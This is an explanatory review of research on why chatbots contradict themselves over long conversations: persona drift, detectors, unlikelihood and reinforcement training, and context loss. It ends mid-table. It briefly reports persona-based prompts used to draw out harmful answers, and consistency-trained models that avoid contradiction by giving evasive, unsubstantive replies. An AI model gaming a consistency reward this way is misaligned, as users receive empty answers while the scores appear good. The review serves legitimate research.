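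Newer evidence suggests that a fading prompt explains at most part of persona drift. The drift away from the assistant character that Lu and colleagues found arose in conversations of up to 15 turns between models with no system prompt and other models playing the user, so there was no prompt to fade. The user's latest message alone also predicted much of how assistant-like the reply would be (R², the share of the variation explained, was between 0.53 and 0.77), but little of how much the model had moved since its previous reply (R² of 0.10). The models mostly reacted to what the user had just written, whereas a model slowly losing its character would depend more on its previous state. The user's message also depended on the conversation so far, though.

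This concerns the character that training gives a model, and a persona from a prompt may behave differently. But Leins and colleagues mention a finding from their own group that points the same way. When a researcher asks a model directly about its persona, its answers stay stable, so the information is still retrievable. But the model becomes less likely to act on it unprompted, much as Maya's chatbot could have her allergy on file and still suggest peanut sauce.

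The persona's position in the input also affects consistency, because developers train models to give system-level instructions more authority than ordinary messages. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines cases in which a persona is no longer in the system prompt but still appears in the conversation. It finds that placing a persona in the system prompt is particularly effective at keeping it stable. Without that placement, whether the chatbot keeps its identity depends on how the conversation continues.

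Models drift partly towards their own habits. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) staged 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When two copies of one model debated, their replies moved towards a style specific to that model, whatever the topic. The same happened when the copies had neutral roles instead of opposing ones. When different models debated, they influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku influenced its partners strongly and changed little, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily swayed. This fits the earlier observation that a chatbot can pick up its partner's instructions.

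### Remedies for drift

If the prompt gets too little attention, one can force the network to give it more. Li, Liu and colleagues did this with a method called split-softmax, which replaces the prompt's share of attention, π, with πᵏ, for some k between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other weights so that the total is still 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. They compared this with repeating the system prompt before the user's messages. Both methods made Llama 2 follow its prompt better but lowered its score on a general knowledge test, and stronger versions of either method lowered it more. For the same drop in that score, split-softmax worked as well as repetition or better overall. Repetition worked better late in the conversation, but it fills the context window with copies of the prompt.

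Chatbot makers can change a network's attention, but their customers usually can't, so Leins and colleagues tested methods that use only text. In some conversations, the software periodically sent the student model its whole persona again. In others, it sent a two-sentence message telling the model to remember the persona. In a third set, a separate model compared the student model's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start and wrote a short correction of any lapses.

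| Remedy | Score at the end (start: 26 to 27.5) | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | – |
| General reminder | 10.6 to 10.9 | 22–27% |
| Whole persona again | 12.9 to 13.2 | 35–38% |
| Targeted correction | 18.9 | 87% |

The ranges cover two schedules, a fixed one and one that intervened only when the score had moved too far. Neither was consistently better. The rates describe the decline after the eighth turn, because no remedy could take effect before then.

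None of the remedies stopped the drift. Targeted correction looks by far the best, but the test favoured it because the correcting model saw the same 18 ratings that determined the final score. It may partly have coached the student to do well on the questionnaire. The method also corrects towards the student's behaviour in the first four turns, so it will preserve any mistakes a model makes in playing the character from the start. Leins and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend resending the whole persona as a reasonable baseline.

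Other remedies monitor or change the network's internal activity. Persona vectors, which Anthropic researchers and others introduced in 2025, assume that a character trait corresponds to a direction in that activity. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers find the direction by taking the average activity when the model shows the trait and subtracting the average when it doesn't. They can then track how far a conversation moves along the direction, or subtract some of it to suppress the trait. Another group has built vectors for both ends of the five main dimensions of personality. Such vectors can make a temperament, such as being outgoing or anxious, more consistent, but they don't determine biographical facts such as which town a character grew up in.

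Lu and colleagues applied the same idea to the assistant character as a whole. Their "Assistant Axis" is the difference between a model's average activity when it acts as itself and its average activity across a large set of other roles. At chosen layers of the network, their method, activation capping, changes the activity h only when it falls too low along that axis v:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

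Here ⟨h, v⟩ measures how assistant-like the activity is and τ is the floor. If v has length 1, the floor is 5 and the reading is 3, the rule adds 2v, which raises the reading to 5. If the reading is 6, nothing changes. On 1,100 prompts that used a persona to draw out harmful answers, the rule cut the harmful answers of two open models by nearly 60% with no loss on four tests of ability. This is a strong safety result but indirect evidence about consistency, because Lu and colleagues counted harmful replies, not contradictions. The method also holds a model to its default character, so it doesn't help a developer who wants a different one.

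Developers can also train a model to stay in character. Leins and colleagues note that *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* reported that rewarding a model for keeping to its persona over whole conversations cut inconsistency by more than 55%. When Kim and colleagues later put questions to the model, it contradicted itself in only about 4% of its answers, but only 20% were substantive, and many had nothing to do with the question. Its combined score was 0.31, against 0.90 for people. Rewarding consistency alone seems to have produced a model that avoids contradiction by saying little of use.

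### Facts the persona leaves out

The most serious objection to fixed personas is that they settle only the facts they list and whatever follows from those facts. A profile that says "I am a lawyer" removes the doctors from the mixture of speakers behind the early chatbots' answers, but the remaining lawyers still differ in other ways. If 60% of them have a brother and the user asks about brothers in two separate chats, the answers will agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, barely better than a coin toss. The profile may have done nothing to improve that probability.

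Defenders of personas can reply that a longer profile covers more, and that large models are good at working out what a profile implies. Kim and colleagues' experiment is a fair test of this because they asked each persona ten questions about basics such as age, work and family, then 40 more that built on its earlier answers. They compared eight groups of ten personas with 63 real people. Five of the groups ran on the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, with the persona supplied as text.

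Four of those five groups contradicted themselves less often than the people did, in 2 to 3% of answers against 6%, so the objection looks weak on that measure. But all five also gave substantive answers less often, to between 38% and 74% of the questions, compared with 86% for the people. Personas on the commercial service Character.ai answered 81% of the questions and contradicted themselves in 25% of their answers. No group matched the people on both measures. When a question goes beyond the obvious, a real person can draw on their own life, but a persona agent must either evade the question or make something up, and then stay consistent with what it made up.

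Some of the resulting contradictions involve more than two statements. One persona made three statements that conflict only when taken together: it named its spouse, later said that this person had died in 2004, and later still dated its marriage certificate to 2018.

Even answers to basic questions sometimes changed. When Kim and colleagues repeated the ten opening questions in a new session, the five text-based groups gave matching answers 79 to 92% of the time. Profiles for commercial chatbots are often much vaguer than those in the study.

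If a developer follows the advice of Kang and colleagues and writes each invented detail down in the profile, the profile becomes a kind of external memory for the chatbot's own statements. *A Heterogeneous Temporal Memory Governance Framework for Long-Term LLM Persona Consistency* (2026) argues that this would not be enough, because remaining the same character depends on style, judgement about time and which requests the character turns down, as well as on remembering facts.

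A persona also describes only the chatbot, so it can't settle the many contradictions that are about the world. Maya's chatbot told her that rice keeps for four days and then that it keeps for one. Even a long description of its personality, followed perfectly, would not have determined which answer to give.

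## Can contradictions be detected and trained away?

A persona can't stop a chatbot from contradicting details it invented during the conversation, so researchers also train a separate program, called a detector, to recognise when two statements conflict. They then use the detector to reject contradictory replies or to train the chatbot itself. Both uses have reduced contradictions, but the gains usually look much larger when the detector measures them than when people do.

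### Sorting pairs of sentences

Most early detectors perform natural language inference, the task of deciding how one sentence (the premise) relates to another (the hypothesis). The premise "I have a brother and three sisters" entails "I have siblings", contradicts "I have a brother and four sisters", and is neutral towards "I drink espresso". *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (2022) names SNLI and MNLI, two general collections of labelled sentence pairs, as the usual training data.

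Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, applied natural language inference to chatbots. They assumed that a contradictory message always conflicts with one particular sentence, either in the persona or in an earlier message. They also defined contradiction loosely to include any two statements the same persona would be unlikely to make. "I'm a lawyer" and "I'm a doctor" therefore count as a contradiction, although one person could be both.

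The Dialogue NLI dataset is based on the conversations in Persona-Chat. Crowdworkers summarised each persona sentence as a triple, such as (I, have pet, dog), and a program attached the same triples to messages that mentioned the same things. Rules then labelled pairs of sentences. Two sentences with the same triple entail each other, while replacing "like" with "dislike", "short" with "tall" or one number with another gives a contradiction. This produced 310,110 training pairs. A detector trained on them labelled 92% of a human-checked test set correctly, while one trained on SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, labelled only 47% correctly.

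Welleck and colleagues used the detector to re-rank candidate replies. The chatbot gives each candidate i a score sᵢ, and the detector gives its confidence cᵢ that the candidate contradicts the persona, or 0 if it finds no contradiction. The new score is

s′ᵢ = sᵢ − λ(s₁ − sₖ)cᵢ

Here s₁ is the highest original score, sₖ is the k-th highest, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In one of their examples, a chatbot whose persona loves country music gave its top score, 0.261, to a reply saying that it does not like country. "I hate country music" scored 0.203, and "I really like country" scored 0.185. For illustration, suppose that λ is 1, the tenth-best score is 0.10 and the detector is certain about both contradictions. The penalty is 0.161, which lowers the first two scores to 0.10 and 0.042, so the chatbot chooses "I really like country" instead.

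Re-ranking the chatbot's candidate replies cut the share of first choices that contradicted its persona from 32.5% to 9.0% on a test set about possessions, from 17.6% to 4.1% on one about likes, and from 8.0% to 5.7% on one about personal attributes. These tests exaggerate how often the chatbot would go wrong, because ten of the roughly thirty candidates were contradictory. In 100 live conversations with each version, crowdworkers marked 23% of the ordinary chatbot's messages as contradictory and 19% of the re-ranked one's. After a correction for strict and lenient raters, the figures were 25% and 16%, with uncertainties of 8 and 6 percentage points, so the improvement is plausible but not firmly established. Re-ranking also checked replies only against the persona, so it could not catch a conflict with an earlier message.

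### Contradictions in whole conversations

Rules that swap words produce only simple contradictions. Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *I like fish, especially dolphins*, collected harder ones for their dataset DECODE. They showed crowdworkers part of a conversation and asked them to continue it, ending with a message that contradicted something the same speaker had said. The workers also marked the earlier messages it contradicted. They wrote 17,713 contradictory conversations, and three other people checked 4,121 of these for the development and test sets. The researchers added an equal number of ordinary conversations, and separately collected 764 conversations between people and chatbots, half of them ending in a contradiction. In one of these, the chatbot said it was a stay-at-home mom and then that it had no children yet.

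This table compares two ways of using the same language model, RoBERTa, to detect contradictions. One reads the whole transcript at once. The other compares the last message with each earlier message by the same speaker and takes the highest probability of contradiction it finds. Both versions in this table were trained on DECODE.

| Test conversations | Accuracy on whole transcript | Accuracy on message pairs |
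|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 96.9% | 93.2% |
| Between people and chatbots | 70.0% | 84.7% |
| Written by people, with the contradicted messages removed | 34.4% | 78.4% |

No contradiction remains in the last row, but the transcript detector still reported one about two times in three. It had apparently learned what a deliberately contradictory last line tends to look like, without checking that line against the rest of the conversation. A detector that compares pairs of messages has to find a conflicting message, which also shows the developer where the conflict is. But it can't resolve a pronoun that refers to the other speaker's words, and it would miss contradictions that only appear when three statements are combined, like the one about a spouse's death in the previous section.

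Accuracy on balanced tests is a poor guide to performance in real conversations, where contradictions are rare. In the 764 conversations with chatbots, 381 of the 8,933 messages were contradictory. When Nie and colleagues ran their best detector on every chatbot message, it found 74% of the contradictions, but only 24% of the messages it flagged were contradictory. The detector's scores are more useful when averaged over many messages. These averages correlated at 0.81 with the rate at which people found contradictions in each type of chatbot.

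A filter can work despite false alarms if it has other replies to choose from. Nie and colleagues had BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion weights, draw 40 candidate words at each step, and re-ranked the resulting replies with the detector. The share of replies that the detector flagged fell from 29.0% to 1.1%, but the share that people judged contradictory fell only from 31.8% to 25.6%. Both starting rates are high because half the conversations in this test were ones that had led to a contradiction. Selecting replies that the detector doesn't flag also selects the contradictions it misses, so Nie and colleagues warned that their automatic figures were probably too optimistic.

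### Lowering the probability of a contradiction

A filter leaves the chatbot unchanged. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, changed the training instead. Ordinary training raises the probability of good replies and never shows the model a bad one marked as bad. Their method adds a term for replies y⁻ that somebody has labelled as contradictions of the preceding text x:

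L = L_ordinary + α · L_unlikelihood

L_unlikelihood = −Σₜ log(1 − p(yₜ⁻ | x, y₁⁻ … yₜ₋₁⁻))

The sum runs over the tokens of the bad reply, and α sets the weight of the new term. A token's contribution to the sum is near 0 when the model gives that token a probability near 0, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 1.

Suppose a chatbot has said that it is a lawyer, and the reply "I'm a doctor" is marked as a contradiction. At the last word, the model gives "doctor" a probability of 0.45 and "lawyer" 0.55, so "doctor" adds −ln(1 − 0.45) ≈ 0.60 to the loss. Let z be the logarithm of the odds of "doctor" against "lawyer", ln(0.45/0.55) ≈ −0.20. The slope of the loss with respect to z is the probability of "doctor", so a training step of size 1 lowers z by 0.45, to −0.65, and the probability falls to 0.34. A second step lowers it to 0.27.

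The same penalty applies to "I'm" and "a", which also appear in the right answer. If their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.9, they add 1.61 and 2.30 to the loss, far more than "doctor" does. Ordinary training on compatible replies has to raise the probabilities of these words again, which is one reason to combine the two loss terms.

Li, Roller and colleagues took their examples from Dialogue NLI, using the entailing and neutral pairs as good replies and the contradictions as bad ones. Their starting model, trained on about 2.2 billion Reddit comments, gave contradictions a perplexity of 12.5 and neutral sentences 36.7, so contradictions were easier for it to predict. They suggest this is because a contradiction often repeats most of the words in the sentence it contradicts. For example, when someone had just said they did not like running, the model rated "I love running" slightly more probable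 than "I despise running".

After unlikelihood training, the perplexity of contradictions rose to 248.9, while that of ordinary conversation rose only from 11.4 to 11.9. The model ranked a neutral sentence above a contradiction 78% of the time, up from 18%. The effect was smaller when the model had to read a full conversation. In that setting, the perplexity of contradictions rose from 35.9 to 63.5, and the model ranked the neutral sentence higher 70% of the time, up from 37%.

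These figures describe how the model rates human-written sentences. Nie and colleagues note that the study did not measure how often the model's own replies contradicted each other. A reply can also contradict an earlier message in wording that no training pair covers.

Researchers kept using inference detectors for several years. In *Recent Trends in Personalized Dialogue Generation*, Chen, Nishida and colleagues (2024) reviewed 17 methods from 2021 to 2023, six of which used inference data or an inference model. One of the six, SimOAP, generates many replies and filters them. Others added inference data to training or used a detector's output as a reward.

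Mistakes by the contradiction detectors limited these methods. In *What Was Your Name Again?*, Lotfi, De Bruyn and colleagues (2022) tested a standard detector using the example of two cats called Snow and Winter. It correctly labelled "they are called snow and puffy" a contradiction, but switched to neutral when the speaker added "I love them a lot." It also treated "They are called winter" as a full match. Lotfi and colleagues got closer to human scores by combining a detector with hand-written rules and a check for the expected words.

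### Language models as judges

More recent work often replaces the detector with a model judge, which can read a whole conversation and needs no training on labelled pairs. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, by Marwa Abdulhai and colleagues, defined three measures and used Llama 3.1 70B to score chatbots that played a patient, a student or a conversation partner.

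- Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of lines that the judge finds compatible with the persona, reading each line on its own.
- Line-to-line consistency is the share of lines that conflict with none of the speaker's earlier lines.
- Question-and-answer consistency uses multiple-choice questions that the judge writes from the persona. The chatbot answers them at each point in the conversation, and the score is the share of answers that match the persona.

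One of their conversations shows how much the result depends on the choice of measure. Ethan's persona is a sustainability coordinator at a Wisconsin brewery who grew up nearby. He introduced himself as a wilderness first responder from the Pacific Northwest, then described rescuing a hiker. The judge marked both lines as breaking the persona. It accepted the next three, about his years with a wilderness charity, because they suited a man who cares about the environment. Ethan therefore scored 0.6 on prompt-to-line consistency, even though the later lines continued the invented story. By the line-to-line measure he did nothing obviously wrong, since the false story is consistent with itself.

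Some researchers don't use a judge. *SPASM* (2026) describes asking the model a fixed set of questions about the persona before each turn, outside the conversation, and measuring how far the embeddings of its answers have moved from those of the original answers.

| Measure | What counts as consistent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue NLI re-ranking | A reply that conflicts with no persona sentence | Conflicts with earlier messages |
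| DECODE message pairs | A reply that conflicts with no single earlier message by the speaker | Conflicts among three or more statements |
| Prompt-to-line | A line that suits the persona when read alone | Clashes between invented facts |
| Line-to-line | A line that conflicts with none of the speaker's earlier lines | Departures from the persona |
| Question-and-answer | Answers that match the persona | Slips when nobody asks |
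| Distance between embeddings | Answers that stay similar to the first ones | Opposite answers in similar words |

All the persona-based measures need a written persona. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) points out that a model imitating an ordinary user from a short chat history has no written persona to be graded against.

It is unclear how far the judges can be trusted. In Abdulhai and colleagues' tables, the judge agreed with human raters 80% of the time on average, and the raters agreed with each other 73% of the time. Their text gives lower averages, 77% and 69%. On the questionnaire measure in casual conversation, the judge agreed with people only half the time. People often disagree about whether a line is consistent, especially when it concerns mood or intention, so agreement with them is a weak test of accuracy.

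Shil and Samui (2026), in *SKG-Eval*, object that nobody can verify whether a language-model judge actually kept track of the earlier messages. They cite a 2025 comparison in which GPT-4o judged factual accuracy well but had trouble with self-contradiction, though newer models may do better. In their method, the language model only extracts claims as triples, much like those in Dialogue NLI. Fixed rules then compare each new claim with the old ones, looking for negations, opposites and changed numbers. The same extracted claims always get the same score, and the method shows which two statements conflict. However, it misses any claim that the language model fails to extract.

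### Rewarding consistency over many turns

Reinforcement learning lets a model write its own replies, gives each a numerical reward, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Abdulhai and colleagues used it to train Llama 3.1 8B, with the judge's prompt-to-line verdict on each line as the reward. The model saw the conversation so far before writing each line, and training conversations had up to 60 lines. Unlike unlikelihood training, this method teaches the model from its own mistakes rather than from sentences somebody else wrote.

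The consistency score rose by 58.5% in open conversation, 20.6% for the student and 37.6% for the patient. If the starting scores match those in the paper's comparison of untrained models, the scores rose from 0.62 to about 0.98, from 0.82 to 0.99 and from 0.66 to 0.90, respectively. Reinforcement learning also beat two other methods of further training, and scores stayed high in longer conversations.

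The same judge supplied both the reward and these scores, the weakness that Nie and colleagues had found in their re-ranking test. Abdulhai and colleagues report that human ratings supported the gains, but people rated only ten conversations from the trained models.

Later work has tried to make the reward harder to exploit. In *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking* (2026), the model first identifies which earlier turns matter for its answer. It is rewarded for finding the right turns without adding irrelevant ones, and for giving an answer that means the same as a reference answer. Fixed criteria and human-readable annotations determine the score, so the model cannot raise it by exploiting a learned judge. This method requires conversations with the relevant turns and the right answers already marked.

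### Changes of mind

Suppose Maya's chatbot tells her, "I said rice keeps for four days, but I was wrong. Treat it as one day." A detector that compares pairs of messages may flag this correction because the two numbers conflict. Training that penalises every such conflict would encourage the chatbot to stand by its mistake. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may penalise justified changes. For example, a simulated patient whose persona describes depression would depart from that persona by recovering gradually during therapy, as well as by recovering implausibly after one kind remark.

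One response is to give the detector more information about each claim. Shil and Samui's system labels a claim as a statement, a piece of advice or a hypothetical, and compares only claims of the same kind. It also separates properties that allow several values, such as having a brother and a sister, from those that allow only one. Another filter exempts legitimate revisions. However, the system can miss real conflicts between claims of different kinds. The chatbot's one-day limit for rice is a statement and its cooking timetable is advice, so the system would probably never compare the two.

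Another approach is to train the model to keep track of what currently holds. *When Instructions Change* (2026) does this for users' instructions. The model lists the instructions and their status in its reasoning, and its reward depends on how well the list matches the correct one. The match is measured by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of listed items that are correct) and recall (the share of correct items that are listed). If three instructions matter and the model lists those three and two others, its recall is 100% but its precision is 60%, so its F1 is 0.75. If only recall counted, a model could get full marks by listing everything it found.

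A model can also change its view too easily. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) identifies this as a cause of drift in an assistant's beliefs about its user, because a passing remark can overwrite a well-founded preference. It proposes making the decision to revise a separate, explicit step. A detector can establish that two statements conflict, but deciding which one to keep requires evidence about why the speaker's position changed.

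### Vague replies

A chatbot that says nothing definite has little to contradict. Unlikelihood training treats neutral sentences as good examples, and a detector that compares pairs of lines should not flag them. One of Abdulhai and colleagues' characters, Deborah, told her partner, "Thank you for sharing your passion for nature, Emilia." The judge marked this as consistent, although it revealed nothing about Deborah. Later she repeated almost the same sentence several times. The persona measure flagged the repeated sentence because it placed her in the wrong part of the country, but a line that only repeats an earlier one will always pass a test that compares lines with each other.

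Deborah's conversation illustrates what the measures accept, not what training did to the model. In the interrogation described in the previous section, the trained model seldom contradicted itself but said little of substance. Kim and colleagues add that, of their eight groups, the two whose developers had trained the model further scored lowest, while the top three relied on prompts or retrieval. This is suggestive, but the prompted groups all ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a newer and stronger model than Llama 3.1 8B, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

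The remedy is to reward useful answers as well as consistent ones. Lotfi and colleagues count "I don't know" as inconsistent when the model has just read the fact, though this would be unfair to a chatbot that lacks the information. *MIMESIS* (2026), a method for training models to imitate customers, uses GPT-5.5 to score consistency with the task, naturalness, the assigned behaviour and its timing. It halves the reward if the model describes the behaviour instead of showing it. But adding scores together lets a strong score offset a weak one, and *MIMESIS* warns that a high total does not guarantee that the model met every condition.

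### Consistent but wrong

These methods don't favour a true statement over an earlier false one. If the chatbot's first answer about rice is wrong, repeating it satisfies every detector described above, while correcting it may be flagged as a contradiction. Some evaluators therefore score consistency and correctness separately. *ToolTurns* (2026) uses one judge to check whether an assistant reuses earlier facts without changing them, and assesses correctness separately. Kim and colleagues search the web for the people, places and institutions that a persona mentions, and count the claims that the evidence refutes. For instance, a simulated student may consistently describe a degree that their university doesn't offer.

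Training on consistency alone could still make errors worse, because a model may learn to rely on its own earlier text. *PAIR* (2026) builds test cases that separate coherence from correctness. In some, the next step fits the conversation but does nothing to solve the task, so a reward that prefers it is measuring coherence rather than correctness. In others, an earlier step contains an error, and the correct next step contradicts it.

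*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) trains against this tendency. It gathers everything the user has said over several turns into a single message. It rewards correct answers, and also rewards replies in the long conversation that the original model would be likely to give if it saw only the single message. This draws the reply towards what the model would have produced without its own earlier mistakes in view. The method depends on the single-message answer being more accurate, and the training data are filtered to ensure that it is. If the chatbot would also get the rice wrong in a fresh chat, this reward would pull it towards the same wrong answer.

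## Why do models lose track of what was said earlier in the same conversation?

A chatbot can miss something the user said earlier, even when the message is still in the context window. Other text may compete with the message for the model's attention, or the model may keep building on an answer it gave before it had all the facts. In a very long conversation, the software may instead have deleted the message or reduced it to a line in a summary.

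### Similar passages compete

Like the system prompt, an earlier message gets only a share of the model's attention, and other text in the window can reduce it. For the text the model needs, the share is

a* = exp(s*) / (exp(s*) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ))

where s* is the score of the needed text and each sⱼ is the score of something else in the window. A score measures how well a piece of text matches what the network is looking for at that moment. Suppose the needed text scores 12 and the rest of the window is 32,000 unrelated tokens that score 0 (illustrative numbers). The needed text then gets 84% of the attention. A single rival passage that also scores 12 cuts this to 46%, so it does more damage than all the unrelated tokens together.

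In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" among other text and asked five small open models for the code. When the other text was random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly at least 96% of the time, even with 32,000 tokens of it. When sentences about the codes of various things filled the same space, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

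Most of the drop in accuracy came from sentences that gave the river a different code. In prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens, the five models were right 97 to 100% of the time without such a sentence and 25 to 52% of the time with at least one. Part of this drop reflects ambiguity rather than poor recall, because nothing in the prompts showed which code was right and a person would have had to guess too. Real conversations often contain similar conflicts because people change their plans. If Maya moves her dinner from Saturday to Sunday, both days stay in the transcript, and the model has to work out from their order which one is current.

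Researchers disagree about whether length alone makes models less reliable. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found them less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. Liu objects that in tests like this, longer inputs also contain more similar text. In his own data, length explained 2 to 8% of the variation in how far the models went wrong, while the share of attention on the right sentence explained 35 to 58%. But length alone sometimes lowered accuracy. Padding a multiple-choice knowledge test with blank space to about 4,000 tokens cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 59% to 36%.

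*The First Drop of Ink* (2026) varied how much of the text surrounding a needed passage was misleadingly similar to it. Performance fell steeply as the share of similar text rose from zero to 10%, and only slightly more beyond that. Removing half of the misleading text would therefore probably help very little.

### Position in the text

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) tested models on questions whose answer appeared in only one of several documents they were given. The models did best when that document came near the beginning or the end. GPT-3.5's accuracy could drop by more than 20 percentage points when the document was in the middle.

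This effect is now much smaller. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test with newer models, placing the right document at five different positions among 20. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek V4 and 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model. Most models still did slightly better when the document was at either end. In Arabic, the gap for DeepSeek V4 rose to 6.2 points.

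Models' scores varied less across positions in the prompt when they reasoned before answering. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek V3.2 did better with reasoning than without. Without reasoning, it failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 38% of these questions and overlooked the most relevant document in another 28%. These errors look more like trouble handling competing text than trouble retrieving text from the middle of the prompt. The test's twenty documents fill only a small part of a million-token window, so it doesn't show how well these models recall a remark from half a million tokens earlier.

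### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Combining several facts that the user mentions at different times is harder than finding one sentence. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much harder in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took 600 complete instructions from existing tests, covering Python functions, database queries, commands to other software, school maths problems, table captions and document summaries. A language model split each instruction into short pieces, which the researchers checked and edited by hand.

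In most of the tasks, GPT-4o-mini then played a user who revealed at most one piece per message. The conversation ended when the chatbot gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. For comparison, the chatbots also received each instruction in a single message, either intact or as a bullet list of its pieces. Laban and colleagues ran every combination of instruction and format ten times on each of 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

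Every model did worse when the instruction came in pieces, and scores fell by 39% on average. When the pieces came together in one bullet list, the models kept 95% of their original score, so splitting the instruction had lost little information. In a smaller test of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two pieces were enough to lower scores. Both models translated a document as well two sentences at a time as all at once, presumably because a new sentence doesn't change the translation of the earlier ones.

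Laban and colleagues divided the drop into losses of ability and reliability. They defined ability as the 90th percentile of a model's ten scores on an instruction, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Ability fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. In split conversations, the best and worst runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points.

The definitions exaggerate this contrast. Four of the six tasks are pass or fail, so each run scores 0 or 100. A model that goes from ten correct runs to three still has a 90th percentile of 100, so the measure records no loss of ability. The figures do show that models could often still solve a problem given in pieces, but not reliably.

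Reducing randomness didn't help much. At the least random setting, GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 points when it received the instructions all at once, but about 30 when they were split across the conversation. A model's replies still vary slightly at that setting, and a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

### Building on an early guess

One of the maths problems is about a boy called Jay making snowballs. The whole problem is three sentences long, but the split version takes five messages.

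| Message | What the user reveals | Best answer so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jay wants to be ready for a snowball fight; how long will it take? | None |
| 2 | The fight is with his sister | None |
| 3 | He makes 20 snowballs an hour | None |
| 4 | He needs 60 | 3 hours, if nothing else matters |
| 5 | Two melt every 15 minutes | 5 hours |

Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and eight melt, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours to reach 60. But suppose the model has already answered "3 hours" after the fourth message. When it learns about the melting, it may adjust that answer instead of starting again. It could calculate that 24 snowballs melt in three hours and add the 1.2 hours Jay needs to replace them, for a total of 4.2 hours. This ignores the snowballs that melt during the extra time. The example is invented, but Laban and colleagues attribute much of the drop to this kind of mistake,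 in which models fill in missing details with assumptions, offer a full solution too early, and then rely on it too heavily.

Their main evidence comes from the code and maths tasks. Models scored 30.9 on average when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they first attempted one in the last fifth. This is only a correlation, and a model might answer early on the problems it is least able to solve. Final answers were also 20 to 300% longer when the instructions were split across turns than when they were given whole, which is consistent with the model patching its old attempts.

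Laban and colleagues ran an experiment, intended as a possible remedy, that tests the mechanism better. At the end of a split conversation, the user restated every piece in one last message. GPT-4o then had all the facts together at the end of the text, but it averaged 76.6% on four of the tasks, compared with 90.9% when it saw the same pieces listed in a fresh chat. The only difference was the earlier conversation, including the model's own replies, so that conversation accounts for about 14 points of the loss.

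Models also neglected the middle of the conversation. In the summarising task, the user supplied new documents with each message. After the eighth message, 20% of the citations in a model's summary were to documents from that message, compared with 8% to documents from the second or third. Stronger models neglected the middle less.

The same thing could happen with a fact about the user. If Maya asks for a dinner menu and mentions the peanut allergy two messages later, the chatbot may replace the noodles in peanut sauce but leave a dressing made with peanut oil, because it is editing the old menu instead of planning a new one.

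### Newer models

In early 2025, the reasoning models OpenAI o3 and DeepSeek R1 lost about as much as the other models. Their replies were a third longer, which left more room for assumptions. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team has since rerun the six tasks on newer models. The average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because The Decoder describes the baseline as the bullet list, and the earlier models lost about 36% against that.

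Other 2026 tests also find a gap, but its size varies. *TurnWise* (2026) compares models with their own single-turn answers and finds that GPT-5 Chat does worse over several turns. In *SCB* (2026), a test of voice assistants, four commercial systems lost 5 to 25 points when the pieces came one at a time instead of in one message. In *ToolTurns*, where assistants use software tools to handle a series of requests, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% on the first request to 68.6% on the second follow-up. Most models lost more at the first follow-up than at the second. But the judge in that test could not see the results of earlier tool use, so it may have marked down some correct answers.

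### When the conversation outgrows the window

All the failures described so far occur while the whole conversation fits in the model's context window. Once it no longer fits, what the model loses depends on whether the software drops the oldest messages or summarises them.

Dropping the oldest messages from a conversation loses the earliest facts first. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added standing instructions, such as asking to see a draft before any email goes out, to conversations of about 100,000 tokens. Keeping only the last five turns preserved essentially none of the instructions given at the start. This method worked well for instructions in the most recent messages of ordinary chats, which it keeps word for word.

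A summary can keep an old fact but leave out a recent one. Across all the methods Wang and colleagues tested, the summaries kept only 17% of the instructions. Results varied widely by model and setting, and GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% in one setting but 6.7% in another. Ordinary chat was the hardest case, perhaps because each test conversation joined about 128 real ones, so the summary had many topics to cover. Summaries kept an instruction more often if it came late in the conversation or if the user had marked it as important. For one summariser, marking it raised the rate from 9% to 22%.

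Results from real use are better. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied 44 sessions in which people worked with a coding assistant. Of 269 requirements that users had stated before a summary, the next summary kept 81%, or about 75% according to a second model judge. These users had stated the requirements as part of their work, and the summariser was probably stronger than most of those in the other study.

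What the summaries lost depended on the kind of requirement:

| What the user had specified | Share lost in the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
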